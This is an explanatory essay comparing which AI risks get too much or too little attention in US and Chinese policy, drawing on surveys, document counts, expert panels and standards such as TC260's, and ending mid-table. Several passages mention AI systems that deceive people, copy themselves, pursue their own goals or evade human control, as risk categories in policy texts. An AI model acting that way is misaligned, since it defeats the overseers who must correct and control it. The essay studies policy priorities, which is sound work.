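# Which emerging-technology risks get too much or too little attention in US and Chinese AI policy

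## What it means for a risk to get too much or too little attention

The United States and China both regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but they rank its risks differently. These risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, lost jobs, political unrest and AI systems that escape human control. Experts on both countries often say that one of these risks gets too much attention and another too little. This debate also covers some related technologies, such as hypersonic missiles.

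Judgements that a risk gets too much or too little attention are hard to pin down. One example is the risk from AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and machines a country uses to detect a nuclear attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. One specialist might say that the public underrates this danger and that other specialists overrate it. Another might call it overrated because policymakers in Washington and Beijing must already know about it. The two may agree entirely on how likely an AI-driven nuclear disaster is, but differ over whose attention counts, and perhaps over whether a danger that officials are already watching needs more attention.

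### Whose attention, and how to measure it

Attention means the time, money, staff and space that people give to one problem rather than to others. Public attention shows up in opinion polls and press coverage, expert attention in surveys and research, and government attention in laws, hearings, budgets, official documents and the tests agencies run on new technology. Any of these can increase or decrease without the others doing the same.

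In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) sorted US congressional hearings, statutes, budgets, press coverage and poll answers since the Second World War into one set of policy topics, so that a topic's share of each could be compared. They found that Congress holds hearings on what worries the public, but that lawmaking follows public worry more loosely. Hearings are easy to hold, while a statute needs majorities in two chambers and usually a president's signature. A new risk can therefore dominate hearings for a year without leading to any legislation. An analyst who counts hearings will then say the risk gets too much attention, while one who counts statutes will say it gets too little.

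Counting documents raises a similar difficulty. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined how 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026 covered 24 risks. It measured breadth (the share of documents that mention a risk) and depth (the share of those documents that set out clear measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more). Security flaws in AI systems appear in 332 documents, nearly half, but only 22% of those set out clear measures. The use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appears in 112, and 43% of those do. Which of the two risks gets more attention therefore depends on whether one measures breadth or depth. The collection also mixes proposals with enacted laws and leaves out general laws that happen to cover AI. It leaves out secret documents too, which matters most for military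 risks.

Comparing countries is even harder because China's legislature holds no comparable series of public hearings, so researchers rely on documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents and graded the overlap between the two countries on each risk as strong, moderate or weak. But the risks people write about can differ from the ones they test for. The same paper found that American AI companies defined and tested for dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with a biological weapon, while Chinese companies acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports.

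### The yardstick

A risk is over-weighted when its share of policy attention exceeds what a stated estimate of its likelihood, severity and tractability would justify, and neglected when its share falls below that level. Tractability is the part of the harm that a realistic effort could prevent. The idea comes from ordinary risk management. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spread their effort in proportion to expected harm.

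An example with invented numbers shows how much the verdict depends on the estimated probability. In it, a legislature gives 30% of its hearing time on new technology to one hazard that would kill a million people. All the other hazards on the agenda together are expected to kill 57,000 people over the next decade. An analyst who puts the chance of the hazard at 0.3% expects 3,000 deaths from it, or 5% of a total of 60,000, and will conclude that it gets too much attention. Another analyst, who puts the chance at 3.8%, expects 38,000 deaths, or 40% of a total of 95,000, and will conclude that it gets too little. The verdict changes at a chance of about 2.4%. Both analysts would call the hazard unlikely, and if nothing like it has ever happened, there may be no data to show whose estimate is better.

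Tractability can reverse the conclusion again. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that good policy could prevent half the harm from the other hazards but only a tenth of the harm from this one. Even on the higher estimate, this hazard then accounts for 3,800 of 32,300 preventable deaths, or about 12%, and 30% of hearing time looks like too much. Matching shares of attention to shares of harm is only a rule of thumb, since the tenth hearing on a subject probably achieves less than the first.

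Actual estimates are no firmer. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's reasoning and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries rated the 24 risks that Hung and colleagues later looked for in federal documents. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hung and colleagues used the survey only to ask which sectors are vulnerable, but the shared list allows a rougher comparison. The table shows Hung and colleagues' document counts beside the survey's estimates for the five risks the experts rated most severe.

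| Risk | Federal documents that mention it, of 684 | Share of those with detailed measures | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 33% | 21.5% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 251 (37%) | 16% | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 43% | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 (3%) | 5% | 18.0% |
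| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 27% | 12.8% |

Concentration of power appears in a twelfth as many documents as competitive pressure, though the experts thought the two about equally likely to end in catastrophe. This suggests that concentration of power may be getting too little attention. The evidence is not conclusive, because the collection leaves out laws that bear on concentrated power without mentioning AI, such as competition law.

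The comparison can suggest neglect but not prove it. The estimates are expert opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the margins of error for these two risks overlap almost completely. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe then fell to 7% for competitive pressure, but only to 11% for concentrated power. Competitive pressure may therefore be easier to address, but the experts could imagine any precautions they liked.

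A risk can also be rated low because it already gets attention. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) recounts that the agency's priorities matched public perceptions of risk better than they matched the staff's ranking. But the staff had rated only the risk that remained after existing controls, and a newsletter, RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, highlighted their caveat that the agency's attention might be keeping some problems small. The same caution applies to the specialist who thinks AI in nuclear command is overrated because officials already know about it, since that argument holds only as long as officials keep paying attention.

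### Why governments overreact and underreact

A witness from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that officials are constantly bombarded with warnings about new technologies. The witness advised officials to ask how soon a technology will arrive, how much it matters, whether the government has the tools to deal with it, and whether those tools can adapt.

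Jones and Baumgartner attribute failures in such sorting to what they call disproportionate information processing, in which the strength of a government's response does not match the strength of the evidence. Leaders can attend to only a few issues at once, so evidence on the rest builds up unnoticed. When an event, a campaign or a new way of seeing the problem forces one of these issues onto the agenda, the government overcorrects. They point out that more Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves, yet most people would recoil from moving counterterrorism money to road safety. On this account, the same risk can get too little attention at one time and too much at another, so a judgment about it needs to specify the date. Their evidence is from the United States, but they suspect that hierarchical systems produce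 less information than open ones, which might make long neglect more likely in China.

Leaders may also overreact or underreact to a risk on purpose. In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019), Maor defines overreaction as policy that imposes real or perceived costs without offsetting benefits, so whether a policy is an overreaction is partly a matter of interpretation. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019), Maor argues that politicians who fear voters overreact to win credit and underreact to escape blame, and that such policies sometimes work. This electoral motive applies more to US leaders than to Chinese leaders.

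Securitisation concerns the kind of attention a risk gets. Scholars of international relations, including Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, use the term for the process by which leaders present an issue as a security threat to justify urgent or exceptional measures. This can be justified, since some threats are real, but it favours risks that have an enemy behind them. The theft of an AI model is much easier to present as a security threat than a slow loss of jobs. Race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest that one country must win, also favours risks that involve an enemy.

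### Who makes AI policy in the two countries

The White House sets the direction of US AI policy through executive orders and plans, while Congress writes laws, votes on budgets and holds hearings. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips and houses the government's AI testing centre. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but older documents call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the centre as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

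The White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The choice of hacking is informative, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not released the text. Without the text, the tests are a poor public measure of American priorities.

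States have acted on AI where Congress has not. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports, which discussed benefits more than risks. California and New York have gone further by requiring developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to adopt safety frameworks, according to Caixin Global.

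In China, the Communist Party's top leadership sets the policy direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into national plans, including the 2017 AI plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator of public AI services. It is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, which ties it closely to the political leadership. Its concerns include content security, which means keeping illegal or politically harmful material out of AI output. Caixin Global lists algorithm filings, mandatory safety assessments and content labels among China's regulatory tools. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, specifies in technical detail what companies should check. In both countries, the armed forces handle military AI largely out of public view.

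Much of the Chinese debate uses the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (defence against hostile acts and political threats). It means safety in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and security in *guojia anquan* (national security). Chinese writers can draw the distinction through context or extra words, but translators into English have to pick one term. A reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may think of systems that escape human control when the passage is about leaked data or forbidden political speech, and the opposite mistake is just as easy. Counting uses of *anquan* therefore reveals little about which risk the writers had in mind. Finding out requires reading each passage, preferably in Chinese as Siddiqui and colleagues did, and noting what harm it describes.

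## What experts and surveys call overrated or underrated

In October 2023, a moderator at EA Global: Boston, an effective altruism conference, asked two specialists on US-China relations whether each of several dangers was overhyped or underhyped relative to public perceptions. Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, works on nuclear policy. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, works more broadly on technology and China. The table shows their answers and any reasons they gave.

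| Hazard | Drexel | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | Underrated in public debate, overrated among experts (no reason) | Overrated, because American and Chinese policymakers must already be very aware of it |
| AI that helps to find nuclear forces or warns of an enemy's intentions | Overrated so far (no reason) | Hard to tell, because there is little discussion of it |
| Biological weapons, with or without AI | No clear rating: very worrying, but not imminent | Underrated, at least in China, which tends to overestimate American military use of biotechnology |
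| Hypersonic missiles | Underrated by the public (no reason) | Overrated by the public as a revolution in warfare, underrated by many policy experts as a cause of escalation |
| Missile defence | No opinion | Overrated, because countries exaggerate its effect on strategic stability |

The moderator asked about the public's views, but both panellists often answered about other groups. On nuclear command, Drexel distinguished public from expert opinion, while Zhao spoke of policymakers. They seem to disagree about the public's view of hypersonic missiles, but they may have had different things in mind. Zhao was talking about how much the missiles change warfare, and Drexel did not say what the public was missing. Zhao's answer on biological weapons is also ambiguous. If Beijing overestimates American military biotechnology, it would presumably overrate the threat. Zhao probably meant that the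 mistaken belief is itself dangerous, because a government that thinks its rival is developing such weapons may develop its own.

These ratings are weak evidence about the size of any danger. Both panellists worked at American think tanks, nobody based in China took part, and each answer was a line or two in a rapid-fire round. Drexel described himself as a generalist and deferred to Zhao on nuclear matters. Neither gave a probability or an estimate of harm, so there is no figure to compare with the share of attention each hazard gets. The answers are also three years old. They are more useful as hypotheses about who misjudges which risks.

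### AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people, though most ask about AI in general rather than weapons. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London (UCL) e-mailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had written recent AI papers on a preprint server. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 replies, about three-quarters of them from universities and research organisations.

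For the central question, respondents named in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, up to three per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Concentration of power drew 3.9%, and existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, drew 3.4%. Only 0.2%, or about seven people, named international competition or conflict, a central theme of AI policy in both Washington and Beijing.

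O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to a public debate that gives the risk great prominence. The figure depends partly on how they divided the categories. They counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, separately at 4.0%. The two together reach at most 7.4%, and adding the neighbouring categories of advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%. If the categories of harmful use are also merged, nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Harmful use still leads after this regrouping, but by about two to one rather than three to one.

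"Misuse" is a vague answer. Karanam, the team's main coder, notes that few researchers who gave this answer described a specific case. Some may have meant engineered viruses and others cheating in exams.

The survey provides little evidence about China. About 8% of the respondents who named a country, some 300 people, worked there, compared with 25% in the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues compare worries by gender, employer and beliefs about the future of AI, but not by country. They also ran the survey only in English, so even a breakdown by country would mainly cover Chinese researchers who publish and answer e-mails in English.

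Respondents' main worries varied with their beliefs about the future of AI. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who rejected the idea. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who already find catastrophe plausible may be the ones who read about it. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

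Other surveys ask researchers for a probability of disaster instead. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents to such surveys analyze the risks carefully. Another researcher, who ignored the invitation, suspects that the people who reply tend to be junior or keen to be heard. This concern about who replies applies at least as much to the UCL survey, because fewer than one in ten of the people invited completed it.

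### Chinese students and experts

The closest thing to a Chinese counterpart is *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two leading universities. Corvino and Li recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each a small sum.

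Four in five students agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and only 7.5% disagreed. Yet 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it, and 61% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Thirty-five percent supported a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it.

The students' answers about extinction depended heavily on the question. When Corvino and Li asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% thought AI could eventually threaten the human race. But when the students ranked risks from AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy (27%), and came third in the full rankings, after surveillance and misinformation. These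 answers can be consistent, because a student can think AI is unlikely to cause extinction and still consider extinction among the worst things it might cause. Quoting only one answer can therefore make the students seem more complacent or more alarmed than they were.

Corvino and Li conclude that these students worry less about AI than Americans do. A YouGov poll of American adults supports this, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction and 58% to 61% supporting a pause. Polling by Rethink Priorities does not support it. American adults, like the students, ranked AI last among causes of extinction, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives, compared with 49% of the Chinese students.

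Comparing students at elite universities with a whole population is also a problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two American polls that used the same sentence, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The polls were a year apart, but they suggest that part of the gap between Chinese students and American adults may come from attending a top university rather than from being Chinese.

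The students may also have censored themselves, as Corvino and Li acknowledge. They gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and their strong support for regulation and cooperation matches the government's position. But their top worry was surveillance, which is not the safest answer to give in China, so they probably did not censor themselves completely, at least on questions that did not name the government.

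There seems to be no public survey of Chinese AI researchers or officials from 2025 or 2026, only a record of individual statements. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, three senior scientists chosen because they are among the most vocal on safety. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects warnings about extreme risks from Chinese experts and officials. MIRI is an American group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, so it has an interest in finding such warnings. Both sources show that some people in China discuss these risks, but neither can show how common the concern is among the thousands of researchers who have said nothing in public.

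### The American and Chinese publics

The Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI than the American public. A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to a New York Times article quoted in *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). The survey was conducted online, and online samples in emerging economies tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

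The polling firm Ipsos found the same pattern when it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI adds Chinese results that Ipsos supplied separately. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half of respondents in either country said these products made them nervous. The share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks had risen nine points from 78% in 2022. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, and only 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the poll. Stanford HAI gives no Chinese figure for trust in government.

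Ipsos repeated the poll in 32 countries in 2026. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans see AI's current effect on society as negative and 10% as positive, while most call it mixed. Americans were the most likely to expect AI to damage their country's economy. Ipsos links this to a wider distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is rigged for the rich. It notes that Canada, Australia and Britain share much of this pessimism. That makes the gap between the US and China harder to attribute to their rivalry.

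None of these polls had people in both countries rank the same list of dangers. They show that Americans are more worried about AI overall than Chinese people are, but not which danger either public would put first. Someone who thinks AI's benefits outweigh its risks may still think that one risk, such as surveillance, gets far too little attention.

### American experts and the American public

Pew Research Center (2025) provides the best-matched comparison of experts with the public. Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts who had been authors or speakers at AI conferences. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The survey also found that 51% of the public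 but only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI.

The gap between experts and the public varies widely by subject. Stanford HAI's summary of the Pew results shows that 73% of experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and 84% expected it to improve medical care, compared with 44%. On employment, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The two groups hardly differed on elections, where only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect. Optimism about news was also low, at 18% of experts and 10% of the public.

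Although the public is more worried about AI than experts are, experts consistently predicted faster progress in a newer set of 68 forecasts run by the Forecasting Research Institute and also summarised by Stanford HAI. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about who will gain from AI and who will lose. Experts have less authority on that question, because knowing how to build an AI system does not make someone an authority on labour markets, and many experts have careers that depend on the technology doing well.

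### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries

Many people who say that catastrophic AI risk gets too much attention assume that this attention distracts from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

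Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, with one group reading about existential threats, another about immediate harms and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

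The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. Those ratings also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the third did not clearly confirm the rise. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

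One result did suggest crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests some effects will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. The drop in the second experiment was therefore more likely due to chance, although this does not rule out a small effect.

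The experiments support the argument in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that concern about one danger from AI usually goes along with concern about others. They do not show that the same holds for governments. Participants can rate every risk highly, but a congressional committee has limited time, so a hearing on extinction can leave less time for job losses. The experiments also measured opinions right after a few minutes of reading, while complaints about distraction usually concern years of press coverage. Claims that catastrophic risk has displaced other subjects in policy need evidence from hearings, budgets or staff time.

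*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If politicians follow what moves voters, they may feel more pressure to act on risks to jobs and children than on existential risk.

### Why worry is not the same as risk

The groups agree most about false information and the abuse of personal data. From a list of possible harms, AI researchers in the UCL survey picked the same top three as the British public: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Chinese students put surveillance and misinformation at the top of their full ranking, and American experts are nearly as pessimistic as the public about elections. The largest disagreements are between American experts and the American public over jobs, and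 between the American and Chinese publics over AI's overall value.

Even when researchers agree about what is worrying, a measure of their concern can't replace an estimate of harm, or vice versa. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Taken literally, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to some 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. If researchers' worries followed expected harm, many more than 3.4% of them should have named existential risk first. Perhaps they do not believe the 5%, or they worry most about harms they can already see or do something about. The surveys also reached different people.

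Questions about likelihood and severity can also produce a different ranking of risks. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues thought false or misleading information was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI with dangerous capabilities. Misinformation may worry so many people because they see it every day, whereas few have encountered a model that could help make a weapon.

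The surveys leave out several hazards. Neither the UCL team's categories nor the students' list of AI risks includes biological weapons or nuclear command, and hypersonic missiles and missile defence are outside the scope of surveys about AI. Zhao and Drexel therefore had no support from these polls when they judged how the public perceives these hazards.

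## Which risks official documents and safety rules name

Laws, standards and official plans show which risks a government names and what, if anything, it requires companies to do about them. In both the US and China, binding rules cover fewer risks than the accompanying plans and guidance.

### How far American and Chinese documents agreed in 2024

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compares how Chinese and American documents discuss AI risks. In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from 2023 or later. These included regulations, executive orders, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out state and city rules, court decisions and international declarations. They read each document line by line and marked every passage on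 a risk or a way of managing one, 430 in total, of which 241 were Chinese and 189 American.

The researchers sorted the risks into eight categories. Seven came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by CSET, and the researchers added the eighth, dangerous capabilities. Two of them independently graded how far the US and China agreed on each risk, then settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant most or all of the passages showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant some overlap with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

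| Risk | Agreement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Users get too little information | Strong | Little, though older Chinese rules apply the idea to how algorithms recommend content |
| Unreliable performance | Strong | Little, though a Chinese standard adds specific tests |
| Failure in unusual conditions | Moderate | Unclear whether Chinese writers use the American definition |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate | American texts dwell on decisions made with AI and on who answers for them |
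| Systems that nobody can explain | Moderate | American texts are more hopeful about solutions |
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate | American texts cover more capabilities, in more detail |
| Weak cybersecurity | Moderate | Both worry about stolen models, but Chinese texts say more about flaws in the surrounding software |
| Loss of privacy | Weak | Not spelled out, though American texts say more about privacy-protecting technology |

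The grades measure whether the two countries understand a risk in the same way, not how much attention either gives it. Two governments could agree about a risk and both neglect it. The details on dangerous capabilities are a better guide to priorities.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI framed the risk of chemical and biological weapons in terms of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other tools such as the internet. In China, the standards committee TC260 mentioned the use of AI to create such weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the passage from a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it put the tests under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. It later renamed the category to refer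 to red lines.

This classification matters because it changes what testers look for. Testers checking content look for forbidden answers, while those checking for uplift look at whether the model brings someone closer to a working weapon. A model could refuse every crude question about poisons and still help a patient user through a series of harmless-looking steps.

American texts also said far more than Chinese ones about AI systems that act on their own, copy themselves or evade human control. The gap was also wide on persuasion. OpenAI's safety framework listed it as a dangerous capability, although the Biden order did not, and Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition of it in China. Part of that gap may reflect different terminology, since Chinese regulators have long had special rules for algorithms that can sway public opinion.

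The mix of sources weakens all these comparisons. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85%, while companies produced only 22. Companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, or 48%. Some of the apparent differences between the United States and China may therefore be differences between officials and companies. The American passages also draw heavily on the Biden order, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a formal score for agreement between coders, so it is hard to know how many grades were close calls.

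### What leaders said, and what they meant by safety

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched in English and Chinese for public statements by officials, senior academics and company leaders about the most extreme risks, such as AI-enabled biological weapons and systems that escape human control.

In China, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. In its 2024 requirements, TC260 told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In Washington, Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. Four senators warned that advanced AI might help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

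Wasil and Durgin deliberately collected only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their paper cannot show how common the concern was. The American and Chinese speakers were also not equivalent, because members of Congress made several of the American statements, while the Chinese warnings came from scientists and a technical committee rather than Party leaders.

The TC260 requirements give a better sense of priorities, because they were more specific about political content than about models that copy themselves. They called for caution with self-copying models. They listed incitement to subvert the state and damage to national unity among the main risks, and companies had to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. A company could check whether it had followed the suspension rule more easily than whether it had been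 cautious enough.

Even when the two countries use the same word, they may have different harms in mind. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words cluster around "safety" in American policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and around *anquan* in Chinese ones. They counted two words as appearing together if both fell within a stretch of 15 words, and scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

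NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of stretches of text that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. In the American texts, the words most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, "stability" came first (0.24), just ahead of words for testing and for rights and interests.

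Guo and Zhang conclude that the two governments use the same words but regulate fundamentally different things. The scores for "safety" cannot prove this, because *anquan* also means security. Words about public order would appear near it even if Chinese officials thought about technical safety exactly as Americans do. A fairer test would compare *anquan* with "safety" and "security" combined.

Another of their results, which does not depend on this word, concerns words linked to many other well-connected words. They take these as a sign of where governments actually intervene. In the Chinese texts, these words were about generated content and labelling. In the American texts, they were areas where people use AI, such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese result fits CAICT's classification of hazardous chemicals as a kind of content.

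### What American federal documents cover

For the US, it is possible to count documents rather than sample them. Hung and colleagues drew their 684 federal documents from AGORA, but there seems to be no comparable count for China. The table adds risks from their study to those compared earlier with expert estimates of catastrophe.

| Risk | Documents that mention it, of 684 | Documents with clear measures |
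|---|---|---|
| Governance that fails to keep up with AI | 267 (39%) | 107 |
| Systems that are unreliable or fail under pressure | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Systems that nobody can explain | 163 (24%) | 72 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
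| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Loss of value in human work and creativity | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Harmful interactions between AI systems | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Federal documents mostly deal with technical failures and familiar regulatory subjects such as privacy. They rarely mention damage to jobs, although jobs are among the public's main worries about AI. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials avoid subjects where people disagree about who should gain or lose, or where no agency is clearly responsible. General labour and environmental laws, which the collection of documents leaves out, may cover some of these harms.

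AI that pursues its own goals appears in 38 documents, compared with 251 that mention competitive pressure to release unsafe systems. The low count is harder to explain by saying that older laws already cover the risk, because few of them were written with anything like it in mind. Both figures count documents equally, so a narrow bill that never passed has the same weight as a major executive order.

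Hung and colleagues also asked whether federal documents pay attention to the parts of the economy that experts consider most vulnerable. For each risk and sector, they converted the experts' rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, into a number between 0 and 1. They then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents

Of the 14 sectors, finance had the widest gap between how vulnerable experts rated it and how often documents mention it, averaged over all 24 risks with extra weight on large gaps. For fraud, experts gave finance the top vulnerability rating of 5, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. Finance appears in 93 documents overall, compared with 415 for national security. The ranking suggests where risks may be getting too little attention, but the size of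 a gap means little because no sector could appear in every document. General banking rules may already cover some of the risks to finance.

A language model classified the documents, which introduces errors. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which hosts the results for the wider archive, warns that the model tended to mark a risk as covered whenever a document used governance language. This probably inflates the count of 267 documents on governance failure.

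In an appendix, Hung and colleagues swap the definitions of two categories, so the description of cyberattacks and weapons appears beside the figures for fraud. If the model used these definitions, 160 federal documents (23%) mention cyberattacks and weapons, not the 112 (16%) listed. That would help explain why so few of the "fraud" documents mention finance, and it would weaken any claim that Washington neglects cyberattacks and weapons.

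### Which risks the current rules make binding

Both countries have changed their rules since 2024. The table shows what the main rules cover, based on Caixin Global, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and the text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Document | Legal force | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|
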